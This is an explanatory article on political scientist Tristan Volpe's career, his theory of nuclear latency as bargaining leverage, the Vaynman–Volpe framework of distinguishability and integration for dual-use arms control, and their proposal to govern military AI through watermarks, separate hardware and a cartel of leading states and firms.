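# Tristan A. Volpe: his career, his work on nuclear and dual use technology, and his views on AI arms control

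## Career and early work on nuclear bargaining

Tristan A. Volpe is a political scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, who studies how technology shapes bargaining, arms races and arms control. Most of his early work concerns nuclear technology, especially governments that used the ability to build a bomb, without building one, to get concessions from stronger states. In 2023 he and the political scientist Jane Vaynman published "Dual Use Deception", a prize-winning article on why states can limit some technologies by treaty but not others, and in 2025 they applied its argument to AI.

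Anyone who proposes an international limit on military AI has to explain how a government could show that it is complying when its hospitals and banks use the same chips and models. Nuclear negotiators have faced a version of this problem since the 1940s, and their long record of agreements, inspections and failures can inform limits on AI.

### Career

Volpe earned a BA in political science from the University of California, Los Angeles, and a PhD in the same subject from George Washington University. He received the PhD in 2015, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's faculty list, *Defense Analysis Department Chair, Dr. Carter Malkasian*. From 2013 to 2015 he was a Lawrence scholar at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a California laboratory that designs US nuclear weapons, where he worked on his dissertation, *Proliferation Persuasion*. During those years he also consulted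 briefly for the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, according to his Carnegie Endowment for International Peace profile, *Tristan Volpe*.

Volpe joined Carnegie, a think tank in Washington, in 2015 as its Stanton nuclear security fellow. He stayed until 2017 and wrote a series of articles on when nuclear technology gives regional powers leverage and how the United States might adapt its policy in response. He then moved to the Naval Postgraduate School. He kept a nonresident fellowship at Carnegie for some years, but it has ended.

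The school belongs to the US Navy and offers master's and doctoral degrees. Volpe's department, Defense Analysis, teaches analytical methods for intelligence, strategy and military operations in an 18-month master's program, according to *Defense Analysis, Naval Postgraduate School* (2024). The program has its roots in special operations. A retired three-star general who now teaches there earned his degree in 1995, in the program's third class, when it was called the "Special Operations Curriculum". In an interview with the NPS Foundation, *Tristan Volpe, PhD*, Volpe said that his students understand the operational side of military competition far better than he ever will, and that he starts from questions that officials need answered. He added that he had never used the phrase "theoretical framework" when briefing an admiral or general.

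On 22 April 2025 Volpe announced on Bluesky that the school had promoted him to associate professor with tenure. He has also taken a sabbatical at the Berlin office of the IFSH, a peace and security research institute based in Hamburg. According to his IFSH profile, *Prof Dr Tristan Volpe*, he is a senior researcher there in a project on arms control and emerging technologies, and his current work includes options for managing arms races over AI.

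### Co-authors

Volpe and Jane Vaynman published "Making Coercion Work Against Russia" in March 2022, weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Vaynman had by then written on technology and arms control with other scholars. The article is the earliest of their joint pieces listed on her War on the Rocks author page, *Jane Vaynman*.

Before that, Volpe worked mainly with Ulrich Kühn. In 2017, a few politicians and commentators in Germany publicly asked whether the country needed its own nuclear weapons, and Kühn and Volpe wrote two articles on the subject. In the *Washington Quarterly*, they asked why a small elite was challenging a taboo. In *Foreign Affairs*, under the title "Keine Atombombe, Bitte" ("No atom bomb, please"), they argued against a German bomb, and journals in Germany and Russia printed translations. IFSH's publication list also includes a 2018 resource page by Kühn,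 Volpe and Bert Thompson that tracked the German debate, and a policy brief from the same year by Kühn, Volpe and four others on 3D printing and the spread of nuclear weapons. The brief is an early sign of Volpe's interest in new civilian technologies that could also serve a weapons program.

Nicholas Miller is Volpe's third regular co-author. In *The Rise of the Autocratic Nuclear Marketplace* (2022), they studied the export of civilian nuclear technology. They found that the United States dominated the market in the 1960s, but the Soviet Union soon caught up, and Russia took the lead after the Cold War. Later in 2022, they and Eric Brewer wrote in *Foreign Affairs* to dispute the common fear that the war in Ukraine would lead many countries to rush to acquire nuclear weapons.

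### Arms control, inspections and nuclear latency

In arms control, states agree to limit the possession or use of particular weapons. Such agreements need verification, a way to check whether a state complies. Its rivals can check using their own intelligence, such as satellite photographs, or through inspections that the state accepts.

Both become harder with dual use technology, which has civilian as well as military applications. Nuclear energy is the classic example. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, which has had its share of one isotope, uranium-235, raised to a few percent. The same machines can continue enriching it to the roughly 90 percent that weapons designers prefer. Reprocessing is the other route to weapons material. A chemical plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or into a bomb. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium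 are the main fissile materials, which form the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, and making them is usually the hardest part of building one.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is meant to separate civilian from military use. Five members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may have nuclear weapons, though they promise to work toward disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire them but keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit their plants, audit their stocks and install cameras and seals to detect missing material. But the treaty does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing, and a member can withdraw on three months' notice. A state can therefore lawfully get a long way toward building a bomb while under inspection.

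Nuclear latency is the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons without having built them. Countries have it to varying degrees, from those struggling to run their first centrifuges to those with tons of separated plutonium in storage. Volpe's early work is about what a government can gain by using this capacity in bargaining.

### The threat and the promise

Volpe's book chapter *Threatening Proliferation* (2018) opens with a pattern that US intelligence noticed in 1975. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea had each hinted that they might build a nuclear bomb while asking Washington for more military help or firmer defense commitments. Japan had done something similar to recover Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since 1945. The CIA expected more such cases, and Volpe lists Pakistan, North Korea, Egypt, Libya, Iran and Saudi Arabia as countries that followed over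 the next four decades.

A superpower may prefer making concessions now to living with another state's nuclear weapons later. An adversary with even a few nuclear weapons can cancel much of a stronger rival's advantage in conventional forces, and a nuclear-armed ally may drag its protector into a local war. Volpe treats bargaining for such concessions as a form of compellence, the use of a threat to make another state do something, as opposed to deterrence, which aims to keep it from acting.

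Some governments chose the tactic, while others fell back on it after being caught. Iran opened talks in 2003 after its secret facilities were exposed, and a former spokesman for its negotiators later described the strategy as "turning threats into opportunities". Libya gave up its centrifuges that year in return for sanctions relief. Volpe's theory centers on a difficulty that both kinds of government face when they bargain.

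This kind of bargaining is difficult because the target must believe both that the challenger will continue toward the bomb if it gets nothing and that it will stop if it gets what it wants. Without the second belief, the target has no reason to make a concession, since it would expect to face a nuclear-armed state anyway. Volpe argues in *Atomic Leverage* (2017), an article in the journal *Security Studies*, that each technical step toward the bomb makes the challenger's threat more credible and its promise to stop less credible.

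A state with little nuclear latency can easily convince others that it will stay non-nuclear, but its threat to build a bomb is weak because the bomb is many years off. Once the state has large enrichment plants and a stockpile, the threat is credible, but the state has to make major concessions to show that it means to stop, such as dismantling plants or letting inspectors go wherever they like. Mature nuclear programs are also hard to reverse. Somewhere between these two positions, the threat is strong enough to worry the target and the state can still make a convincing promise easily. Volpe calls this the sweet spot, or the Goldilocks zone, and locates it at the point where a country first becomes able to produce fissile material.

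A graph of leverage against latency would thus look like an upside-down U. As a doctoral student, Volpe held that less latency yields more coercive benefits, in the words of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's profile, *Tristan Volpe*. This differs less than it seems from his later view. In *Proliferation Persuasion* he set out to explain why states with enrichment or reprocessing plants so often wait for years without building a weapon, so he looked only at countries already at the top of the curve, where more latency means less leverage. The article, and then the book *Leveraging Latency* (2023), added the left side of the curve, where leverage rises with latency.

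The dissertation also lists ways to make the promise believable. A state can accept limits on its breakout capacity (how fast it could produce material for a bomb), bring in a third country as mediator, or agree to confidence-building measures. In Volpe's early work, arms control is thus something a threatening state offers in exchange for concessions, and it becomes harder to offer as the underlying technology advances.

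If the theory is right, it counts against the common assumption that more power makes a state better at coercion. Strong states often fail to coerce weak ones, despite their armies. A weak state with a modest nuclear program may do better, because it can threaten to upset the balance of power while offering to leave it alone. More nuclear capability would not help it, and past a certain point would make coercion harder.

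Volpe tests his theory with historical case studies. The article covers South Korea, Japan and North Korea, and the book covers Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. He worked out where the sweet spot should lie before he selected the article's cases, which somewhat reduces the risk that he fitted the theory to the outcomes. The countries also range from close US allies to sworn enemies, which strengthens the evidence. But only a handful of states have ever been able to make fissile material, so there are few cases to study, and much else changes over the ten or twenty years in which a program grows, so its effects are hard to isolate.

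### North Korea at three levels of latency

The dissertation, the article and the book all cover North Korea, whose nuclear program has been through every stage. The public record gives a fair idea of how the theory works and where it is open to doubt.

In the 1980s North Korea was still building up its nuclear complex at Yongbyon. If it had threatened to make plutonium, it would have needed years to do so, and the United States would have had plenty of time to prevent it by other means. At this level of nuclear capability, a promise of restraint is easy to make and has little value.

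By the early 1990s the reactor was running and the reprocessing plant was close to completion. North Korea threatened to produce plutonium for weapons unless the United States provided energy assistance, and this time it got a deal. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze the reactor and the reprocessing plant, with IAEA inspectors on site to confirm the freeze. In return, the United States arranged deliveries of fuel oil and the construction of two power reactors of a type less suited to weapons. The freeze was fairly easy to check because it concerned a few large buildings at a known location. Although this was the sweet spot as Volpe describes it, the CIA thought the chances were even that North Korea already had one or two bombs, and US officials considered a military strike before they settled.

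The third stage began in 2002, when a US delegation confronted North Korea with evidence of a secret enrichment program. North Korea returned to bargaining in the Six-Party Talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea. In 2006 it tested a weapon, which strictly speaking ended its latency. Its threat was now about as credible as it could be, but to make a convincing promise it would have had to hand over plutonium and weapons and open the country to a search for centrifuges that could be almost anywhere. North Korea still obtained some fuel oil and, in 2008, its removal from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. The talks broke down over verification at the end of that year.

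The sequence fits the curve, but it also fits the simpler explanation that US officials stopped believing North Korea because it had cheated on the previous deal. On that reading, North Korea's record and intentions mattered more than the size of its program.

### Fuhrmann's rival account

Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist now at the University of Texas at Austin, emphasizes intentions. His book *Influence Without Arms* appeared in 2024, a year after Volpe's *Leveraging Latency*, and covers much of the same ground. The two are friendly critics. Fuhrmann wrote an endorsement for Volpe's book, and Volpe reviewed Fuhrmann's for a scholarly roundtable in 2026.

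Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, distinguishes three ways a state can practice deterrence without a bomb. In deterrence by proliferation, which is close to what Volpe describes, a state threatens to build a bomb unless others treat it well. Spain tried this in 1973, when its government showed Henry Kissinger a study of how quickly it could make a weapon. In deterrence by delayed attack, a state lets its enemies know that it could assemble and use a bomb after an invasion. Deterrence by doubt requires a state to be so close to having a bomb that nobody can be sure it does not have one.

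Fuhrmann argues that having enrichment or reprocessing plants and a "restrained" program helps with all three. He defines a program as unrestrained when the leadership has decided to build the bomb, the project is a high national priority with broad domestic support, and nobody intends to turn back. He tested the argument with 20 case studies and statistical models. States that combined the technology with restraint had fewer crises, closer foreign policy alignment with their rivals, and adversaries that were less likely to go nuclear. US allies in this group also received more American troops. When states combined the technology with an unrestrained program, deterrence was less reliable and the risks of preventive attack and arms racing rose.

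Fuhrmann agrees with Volpe that reassurance is essential and credits him with drawing attention to it, but he thinks being technologically closer to a bomb is better for deterrence. Their main disagreement is over whether a country can become more capable without becoming less reassuring. Volpe argues that a larger nuclear program makes it harder to promise credibly not to build a bomb, while Fuhrmann thinks a government can own large plants and still be believed if its politics don't alarm others.

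Part of the dispute goes away once deterrence is separated from bargaining. A state that wants to deter an invader gains from being a few weeks away from a weapon and does not have to promise to stop there, as it would if it wanted to trade restraint for concessions. Many of Fuhrmann's measures, such as the number of crises, also reflect general caution among other governments, which can exist without any demand or negotiation. His findings could therefore hold for deterrence while Volpe's curve holds for bargaining.

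Both theories would lead one to expect trouble over Iran, so recent events there do not settle the matter. In April 2025 Fuhrmann judged that Iran had the technology it needed but was weakened by the belief among some US and Israeli officials that it was determined to build a bomb. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that June and went to war with it in February 2026. Under Volpe's theory, Iran would be well past the sweet spot, with a program too advanced for its assurances to be believed. Under Fuhrmann's, it would be a state that others did not see as restrained.

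Japan is the more interesting test because it has had both great capability and great trust for decades. Fuhrmann considers it one of the countries best placed to use this kind of influence, and repeated that judgment in August 2026. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann 2026) also names high stakes as a condition, because the threat is hard to believe without them. On a strict reading of Volpe's curve, Japan should struggle to convince others of its restraint, but it plainly does not. In Volpe's defense, Japan's reputation may depend on leaving the threat unspoken, and an open demand on Washington could damage it. Both Volpe's and Fuhrmann's arguments are also limited when an ally targets its protector, because the threat works only if the protector opposes the ally getting the bomb. Donald Trump has in the past endorsed the idea of a Japanese bomb, and Fuhrmann notes that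 if this became US policy, Japan would have nothing left to bargain with in Washington.

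## Why some dual use technologies can be limited by treaty and others cannot

A promise of restraint is of little use in bargaining if nobody can check it, but letting others check it carries risks. Vaynman had studied those risks with the political scientist Andrew Coe before she worked with Volpe. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals arm when they could in principle negotiate the result their weapons would have produced and save the money. Governments spent about 2.2 percent of world output on their militaries in 2016. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect.

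Their answer is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how best to attack the base, or how good its other weapons are. An agreement has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that it weakens the state under inspection.

Coe and Vaynman express this in a model with two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. If the monitoring state relies only on its own intelligence, a deal can hold when

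δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side is what the first state expects to gain by cheating. In any period, its attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. W − V is how much better it would do in a conflict once armed than if the deal collapsed. The left side is what it stands to lose. S is the surplus the two states create by avoiding an arms race or a war. The first state forfeits its reward if the attempt succeeds, since the new weapons then become known, or if the attempt fails and the rival detects it, which has probability τ. The factor δ discounts the future.

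Inspections make cheating easier to detect, which makes an agreement more workable. But they also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict, and if they reveal enough, that state gains more by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned. No agreement is possible when every level of inspection is either too weak to catch cheating or too revealing to be safe.

The historical evidence comes from Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had nothing to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited battleships, which foreign spies could count without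 permission.

This explains why arms control is rare in general, but not why states that would never let a rival inspect their satellites let inspectors into their uranium plants. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe argue that the difference depends heavily on how a technology's military and civilian uses relate to each other. The article won the 2023 Robert O. Keohane Award, which the journal International Organization gives for the best research article it has published by an untenured scholar.

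### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every weapon has a civilian relative, so calling a technology "dual use" explains little. Vaynman and Volpe replace the label with two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and they judge it by four attributes:

- **Physical properties.** A warship has heavy guns and armor that a freighter lacks. A dangerous microbe is too small to see, and it may be just as useful for medical research as for a weapon.
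- **Development pathway.** If military and civilian programs need the same equipment and methods, a weapons program can get a long way under civilian cover.
- **Deployment.** A missile in a remote underground silo looks nothing like a space rocket on an open launch pad.
- **Speed of conversion.** The longer it takes to turn a civilian asset into a military one, the more time rivals have to notice.

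When distinguishability is low, states need a great deal of information to catch a violation, which Vaynman and Volpe call a detection constraint. States can spend more on intelligence or ask for closer inspections, but either step makes an agreement harder to reach.

The concept adapts an older one from research on the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look threatening to another. Scholars had long asked whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. In a 2019 article about 3D printing and nuclear programs, "Dual-Use Distinguishability", Volpe asked whether they can tell civilian use from military use. *Dual Use Deception* credits that article with the idea.

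Integration is how widely a technology is used across a state's armed forces and civilian economy. Its two attributes, pervasiveness and marginal cost, come from economists' work on general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and the computer. A pervasive technology has many uses, and a low cost per unit encourages people to find more.

High integration creates a disclosure constraint because inspections can reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. Suppose two states ban armed drones and let each other's inspectors into civilian drone factories. The inspectors might find weaknesses that the civilian drones share with unarmed military drones. They would learn where the other government would build more drones in wartime, which would help their own state choose targets for bombing or sabotage. They might also copy a valuable power system for their own industry. Inspectors can also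 see any other military equipment located beside the technology they are inspecting.

Vaynman and Volpe score a technology's military and civilian integration separately because the two can differ. Armies use artillery for many missions, for example, while civilians use it for little except triggering avalanches safely. Only a few specialized military units handle chemical weapons, but the chemical industry supplies nearly every part of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments care somewhat more about protecting military secrets than commercial ones.

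| Distinguishability | Integration | Expected outcome | Example | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Permissive zone: few obstacles and the best prospects for agreement | Long-range rockets after 1970 | 2 |
| Low | High | Dead zone: both constraints are severe and arms control fails | Space technology after 1970 | 5 |
| Low | Low | Detection constraint: narrow agreements with intrusive inspections | Nuclear technology | 6 |
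| High | High | Disclosure constraint: agreements that avoid or restrict inspections | Warships | 16 |

To test these predictions, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, leaving out components and enabling technologies. They identified 24, five of which changed category over time, so the data set has 29 episodes. Their online appendix to *Dual Use Deception* (2023) describes the method. For each technology, the coder defines its boundaries, traces its history, scores it as high or low on the two scales, and records any attempt at an agreement, along with governments' worries about security.

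### Rockets

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their long-range missiles and certain other strategic forces at existing levels. Long-range rockets were then expensive and had few uses, so their integration was low. Their distinguishability was also low. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik on a modified R-7 missile, and NASA put its early Mercury capsules into orbit on modified Atlas missiles. US intelligence reported in 1962 that the Soviet space and missile programs shared boosters and launch facilities. American satellites could find those facilities but could not show what each rocket was for.

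Washington therefore asked for extensive disclosure and inspection. Each side would have to declare its missile and space rocket factories, give notice of every launch, and let observers examine the vehicle beforehand. Each would also have to explain how it planned to use each space booster, so that neither could stockpile boosters for conversion into missiles. Moscow rejected the inspections, and the talks failed.

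By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets had become clearly different. Missiles stood in hardened silos and had to be ready at short notice. Space rockets became larger, kept using liquid fuel, and spent days on open pads at well-known sites. In a 1971 estimate, US intelligence analysts easily distinguished the two. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT agreements of 1972 and 1979 limited missiles and relied on each side's own intelligence to verify compliance.

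Better satellites could also explain the change, and Vaynman and Volpe cite works that make this case, including Vaynman's own article with Coe. They reply that analysts in 1971 pointed to differences between the rockets themselves and did not emphasize sharper pictures. That is good evidence that distinguishability rose, but satellites were still needed to see the difference between a silo and a launch pad.

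The failure in 1964 had other causes too. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the Soviet Union expected to catch up soon and did not want to be held in second place. American officials privately doubted their own proposal, because inspections connected with a ban on re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might reveal how US warheads worked. This second reason fits the theory badly, because Vaynman and Volpe score the technology low on integration and therefore expect it to be fairly safe to inspect.

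### Anti-satellite weapons

In the 1960s, by contrast, satellites were few and specialized, and US intelligence could usually work out what a Soviet one was for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American officials trusted their own means of detection.

During the 1970s, spacecraft became able to maneuver and dock. A vehicle that can approach a satellite to repair it can also destroy it, so distinguishability fell. Armed forces began to use satellites for conventional operations, and companies used them for shipping and surveying, so integration rose. Both superpowers saw dangers in an arms race over anti-satellite weapons, yet talks in 1978–79 and 1987–89 produced no agreement, and the United States rejected Soviet proposals in the early 1980s.

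The dispute over the Space Shuttle illustrates the detection problem. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the shuttle, then in development, on the list of banned anti-satellite systems. The Americans regarded it as civilian and refused, but they struggled to prove that it would never attack anything. In 1984 the Reagan administration described both constraints in a report to Congress. It considered a comprehensive ban impossible to verify because spacecraft built for other missions could serve as weapons, and warned that giving Soviet inspectors access to American space systems could create "an unacceptable risk".

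Some scholars blame the collapse of détente for the failure of the first talks on space weapons. Vaynman and Volpe point out that those talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and that the same governments signed SALT II in June of that year. This comparison is the most persuasive in *Dual Use Deception*, because the two rivals and the political climate were roughly the same while the technology differed. The later talks are weaker evidence, because a government that wants to keep its options in space has good reason to call a ban unverifiable, and officials' stated reasons alone can't rule out that motive. Vaynman and Volpe refer readers to Aaron Bateman's work for a different view of the late 1980s.

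### Nuclear inspections

Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart by any of the four attributes, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty's narrow ban on weapons depends on inspections of civilian plants. A US official explained in 1967 that satellites and spies could often find a nuclear facility, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection".

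Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted this because nuclear technology is isolated. It generates power, arms a separate part of the military and has few other uses. An inspector who sees everything in an enrichment plant learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or air bases. West German officials complained in 1967 that Soviet inspectors might steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they raised no wider military objection. They also saw an advantage in inspections, because Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

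Later agreements followed the same pattern. After inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden, the 1997 Additional Protocol gave the IAEA more intrusive powers, though still within nuclear sites. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted exceptionally close monitoring of its nuclear program but refused to discuss limits on anything else.

Isolation narrows the risk but does not necessarily make it small. Inspection data can still help an adversary target nuclear plants, which matters a great deal to a state whose adversaries are prepared to bomb them. In Coe and Vaynman's Iraqi case, Saddam Hussein feared what the United States would do with the information, and his fear came as much from American intentions as from the technologies under inspection.

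### Warships and other conventional weapons

Sixteen of the 29 episodes concern technologies that are easy to recognize and widely used. Most are conventional weapons, and states have limited many of them. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers without inspections, since foreign intelligence services could tell from a shipyard's work whether it was building a warship. When states did need inspections, they restricted them. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited where inspectors could go and when. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed very intrusive visits but ended them after a set period.

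These cases are better evidence about the form agreements take than about how often states reach them. In three of the 16 (airships, railway guns and torpedoes), the victors in a war imposed the limits on the losers. Vaynman and Volpe call these three neutral because a defeated country has to accept inspections whatever they reveal.

### How far the evidence goes

Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. This result is impressive if the ratings are sound, but they made the ratings themselves, and several of their choices are open to question.

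Under the codebook, coders weigh the attributes by their importance in each case, without fixed weights. That is reasonable for technologies as different as microbes and battleships, but a coder who knows the outcome could let it influence the score. The evidence for the score and the outcome can also overlap. Vaynman and Volpe use the Reagan administration's 1984 report to show both that military and civilian uses of space technology had become hard to distinguish and that this difficulty blocked an agreement. The report may well be right on both points, but it is a single source, and the administration had an interest in the matter.

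The high and low scores also leave out differences that can decide the outcome. Chemical and biological technology after 1953 both score low on distinguishability, low on military integration and high on civilian integration. Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless put chemicals under the detection constraint, where the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 counts as a success for the theory, and biotechnology in the dead zone. They explain that the chemical industry was mature, already used to government inspectors and had fewer secrets left to lose, while biotechnology companies were guarding new discoveries. This explanation is sensible, but it comes from studying the negotiations. Someone working only from the scores and the assumption that military secrets matter most would have put both technologies under the detection constraint.

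That category is also a lenient test of the theory. Vaynman and Volpe expect states to overcome the detection problem there with narrow agreements and intrusive inspections. States did this with nuclear technology but failed to do it with rockets in 1964, and Vaynman and Volpe count both episodes as strong support.

The theory isolates the effect of technology with "all else being equal", but other factors usually differ too. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) asks why adversaries negotiate at all, a question that comes before verification. It matters for motor vehicles, which sit in the dead zone because a pickup truck with a mounted machine gun is an ordinary truck once the gun is removed. No treaty limits motor vehicles, and Vaynman and Volpe count this as strong support for the theory, although they describe no attempt to negotiate one. They treat hypersonic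 vehicles and early firearms as neutral because other factors made arms control unattractive. By that standard motor vehicles should be neutral too, which would leave four episodes in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953.

One of those four produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspections. The United States had already decided to give up its own program because it saw little military use for such weapons, and it assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat. The Soviet Union went on to invest heavily in a secret program. Later negotiations to add a verification protocol failed in the early 2000s, partly because biotechnology companies opposed inspections. Vaynman and Volpe rate the episode as moderate support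 for their argument, and suggest that no treaty might have been better than one with such compliance problems.

Vaynman and Volpe classify civilian biotechnology as highly integrated from 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA, but they also say its uses multiplied only after 1973, when genetic engineering became practical. If the second period began in 1973, the convention would fall outside the dead zone and only the failed protocol would fall inside it. This would better fit the theory's prediction of failure in the dead zone, but the theory would then have to explain why the convention is a broad ban without inspections in a category where it predicts narrow bans with inspections.

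By Vaynman and Volpe's own dating, the convention shows that states can sign an agreement in the dead zone when they think cheating would gain the other side little, though in this case they could not verify it. This finding is narrower than the article's hypothesis that severe detection and disclosure constraints "doom arms control agreements". Vaynman and Volpe extend the argument to AI in that broader form in their conclusion.

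## Vaynman and Volpe's proposal for governing military AI

In the conclusion to their 2023 article, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and predict that states will fail to limit military AI by treaty, even once they understand the technology better. Military AI systems will probably resemble civilian ones, because any sign of their purpose lies deep in their code. Even if armies develop distinctive kinds of AI, a rival will have to look inside a system to recognize one. Governments will resist such inspections because the same AI will be built into many other weapons and commercial products, and even a limited inspection could reveal something about all of them.

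Vaynman and Volpe propose managing behavior instead of limiting capabilities. States would agree to ban certain uses of a technology and watch for the effects of those uses, without trying to find out who has built what. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, an older rule of this kind, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which is hard to hide, but not their production. Vaynman and Volpe concede that other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. How much that matters depends on the weapon. A government can absorb one drone strike and then retaliate, but it might not be able to do the same after a cyberattack that disables its air defenses at the start of a war.

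The prediction about AI also goes beyond the cases in the study, which covered only weapons and weapon platforms. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that merely enhance other weapons, such as propulsion and stealth, and they describe AI as mainly this sort of technology. They had a good reason to leave them out. Most would have scored as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and no treaty limits them, so they would have seemed to confirm the theory. But states had little to gain from limiting them anyway, so the lack of treaties is little evidence about verification. The closest evidence on AI is the record of cyber weapons and drones, both in the dead zone, and the study follows them only to 2020.

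### AI as an enabling technology

Vaynman and Volpe returned to the subject in September 2025 with the paper "Competition and Collusion". Perry World House, an international affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania, and RAND, a US research organization, commissioned it for the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Vaynman and Volpe define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous AI that matches or surpasses people at most economically valuable work, and assume it could arrive by the early to mid-2030s. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, expects in the same collection that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Vaynman and Volpe say their argument does not depend much on the date, but an earlier arrival would leave governments less time to reach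 any agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe reject the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI". Nuclear inspectors visit dedicated plants and learn little about a country's other forces. Foundation models are large AI models that companies adapt to many tasks. To check one, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the state uses it. Vaynman and Volpe believe no government would accept this. They call the barriers insurmountable "regardless of political conditions", but their 2023 study can't support a claim that strong because it set political factors aside.

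Vaynman and Volpe propose treating AI as an enabling technology, like electricity, rather than as a weapon in its own right. Because AI changes the things it goes into, they ask whether it makes a given ship, missile or drone easier or harder to distinguish from its civilian counterparts. Among earlier enabling technologies, the internal combustion engine and stealth made military platforms more distinctive, while digital computing and advanced manufacturing made them less so. Vaynman and Volpe present this pattern as a finding of their earlier research, but they did not score enabling technologies as cases in the 2023 study, so these four are better read as illustrations.

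Without intervention, Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make military and civilian technology harder to tell apart. A military can retrain a civilian AI system for a new task in hours, while converting older technologies took months. AI also removes visible features, since a ship without a crew needs no cabins or life support. A cargo vessel with AI navigation and missile launchers could pass for an ordinary merchant ship. Even cruise missiles, which have long been easy to recognize, are starting to use the same advances in autonomy as small commercial drones.

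Governments could instead make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe's main precedent is the decision to put missiles in silos while space rockets stayed on open pads. The comparison has a weakness that they partly acknowledge. In the 1960s and 1970s, armed forces wanted missiles that could survive an attack and space agencies wanted rockets that could lift more, so planners were not trying to make missiles recognizable. Each side had its own reasons to keep these designs, and its rival could see the result from orbit. A military will be tempted to drop a standard that serves only to make its weapons recognizable, since it gains nothing from it in battle. Some of the measures they suggest are less vulnerable to this problem. For example, armed forces already have security reasons to run their AI on isolated networks.

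### A delivery drone and an attack drone

Suppose a company makes a parcel delivery drone with a camera, a small computer and an AI model that avoids obstacles and finds the right doorstep. An army buys the same drone, replaces the parcel with an explosive and retrains the model to find armored vehicles.

Without common standards, a foreign inspector in a warehouse full of these drones cannot tell which kind they are, because the airframes are identical and the explosives may be stored elsewhere. The inspector would have to examine the software to learn whether it can recognize a tank. This examination would reveal the company's navigation technology, and perhaps how the army's other drones choose their targets.

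Under the standards Vaynman and Volpe propose, the attack drone would run on a special military chip and carry a cryptographic identifier. Its developers would train the model on a network cut off from civilian ones, and the drone would record its decisions in a form people can follow. The inspector could then count the military drones by checking their chips and identifiers, without opening the software. If an unmarked drone turned up on a battlefield carrying explosives, that alone would show its owner had broken the rules.

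The standards work less well against a government that plans to cheat. It could keep ten thousand unmarked delivery drones in a commercial warehouse, store the targeting software on a disk in another building, and install the software the night before an attack. Until then, the drones would pass as civilian in every test the inspector is allowed to make.

### The AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe would leave these standards to an "AI cartel", a small group of leading states and companies. They do not list its members, but they name the United States, China and the European Union as powers with significant AI capabilities, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as companies that have supported safety standards. They argue that a cartel works best when its members have similar interests and capabilities, because they can then coordinate and punish defectors together.

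Rivals would join because each would gain from recognizable weapons. A state could use a visible military buildup to deter others, and it would have less reason to fear a hidden buildup by its rivals. Members would also keep the option of a treaty on a particular weapon if it later became too dangerous or too expensive. The cartel would not cap the number of AI weapons anyone could have, so it would be a preparation for arms control rather than arms control in the usual sense.

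Its members would start by requiring military AI systems to carry watermarks, digital signatures that identify them as military. Watermarks would be optional for civilian systems, which seems to be a mistake, since a mark that civilian systems may also carry is weaker evidence that a system is military. Members would then separate military from civilian hardware, through dedicated chips or special configurations, and develop military AI on computers with no connection to civilian networks.

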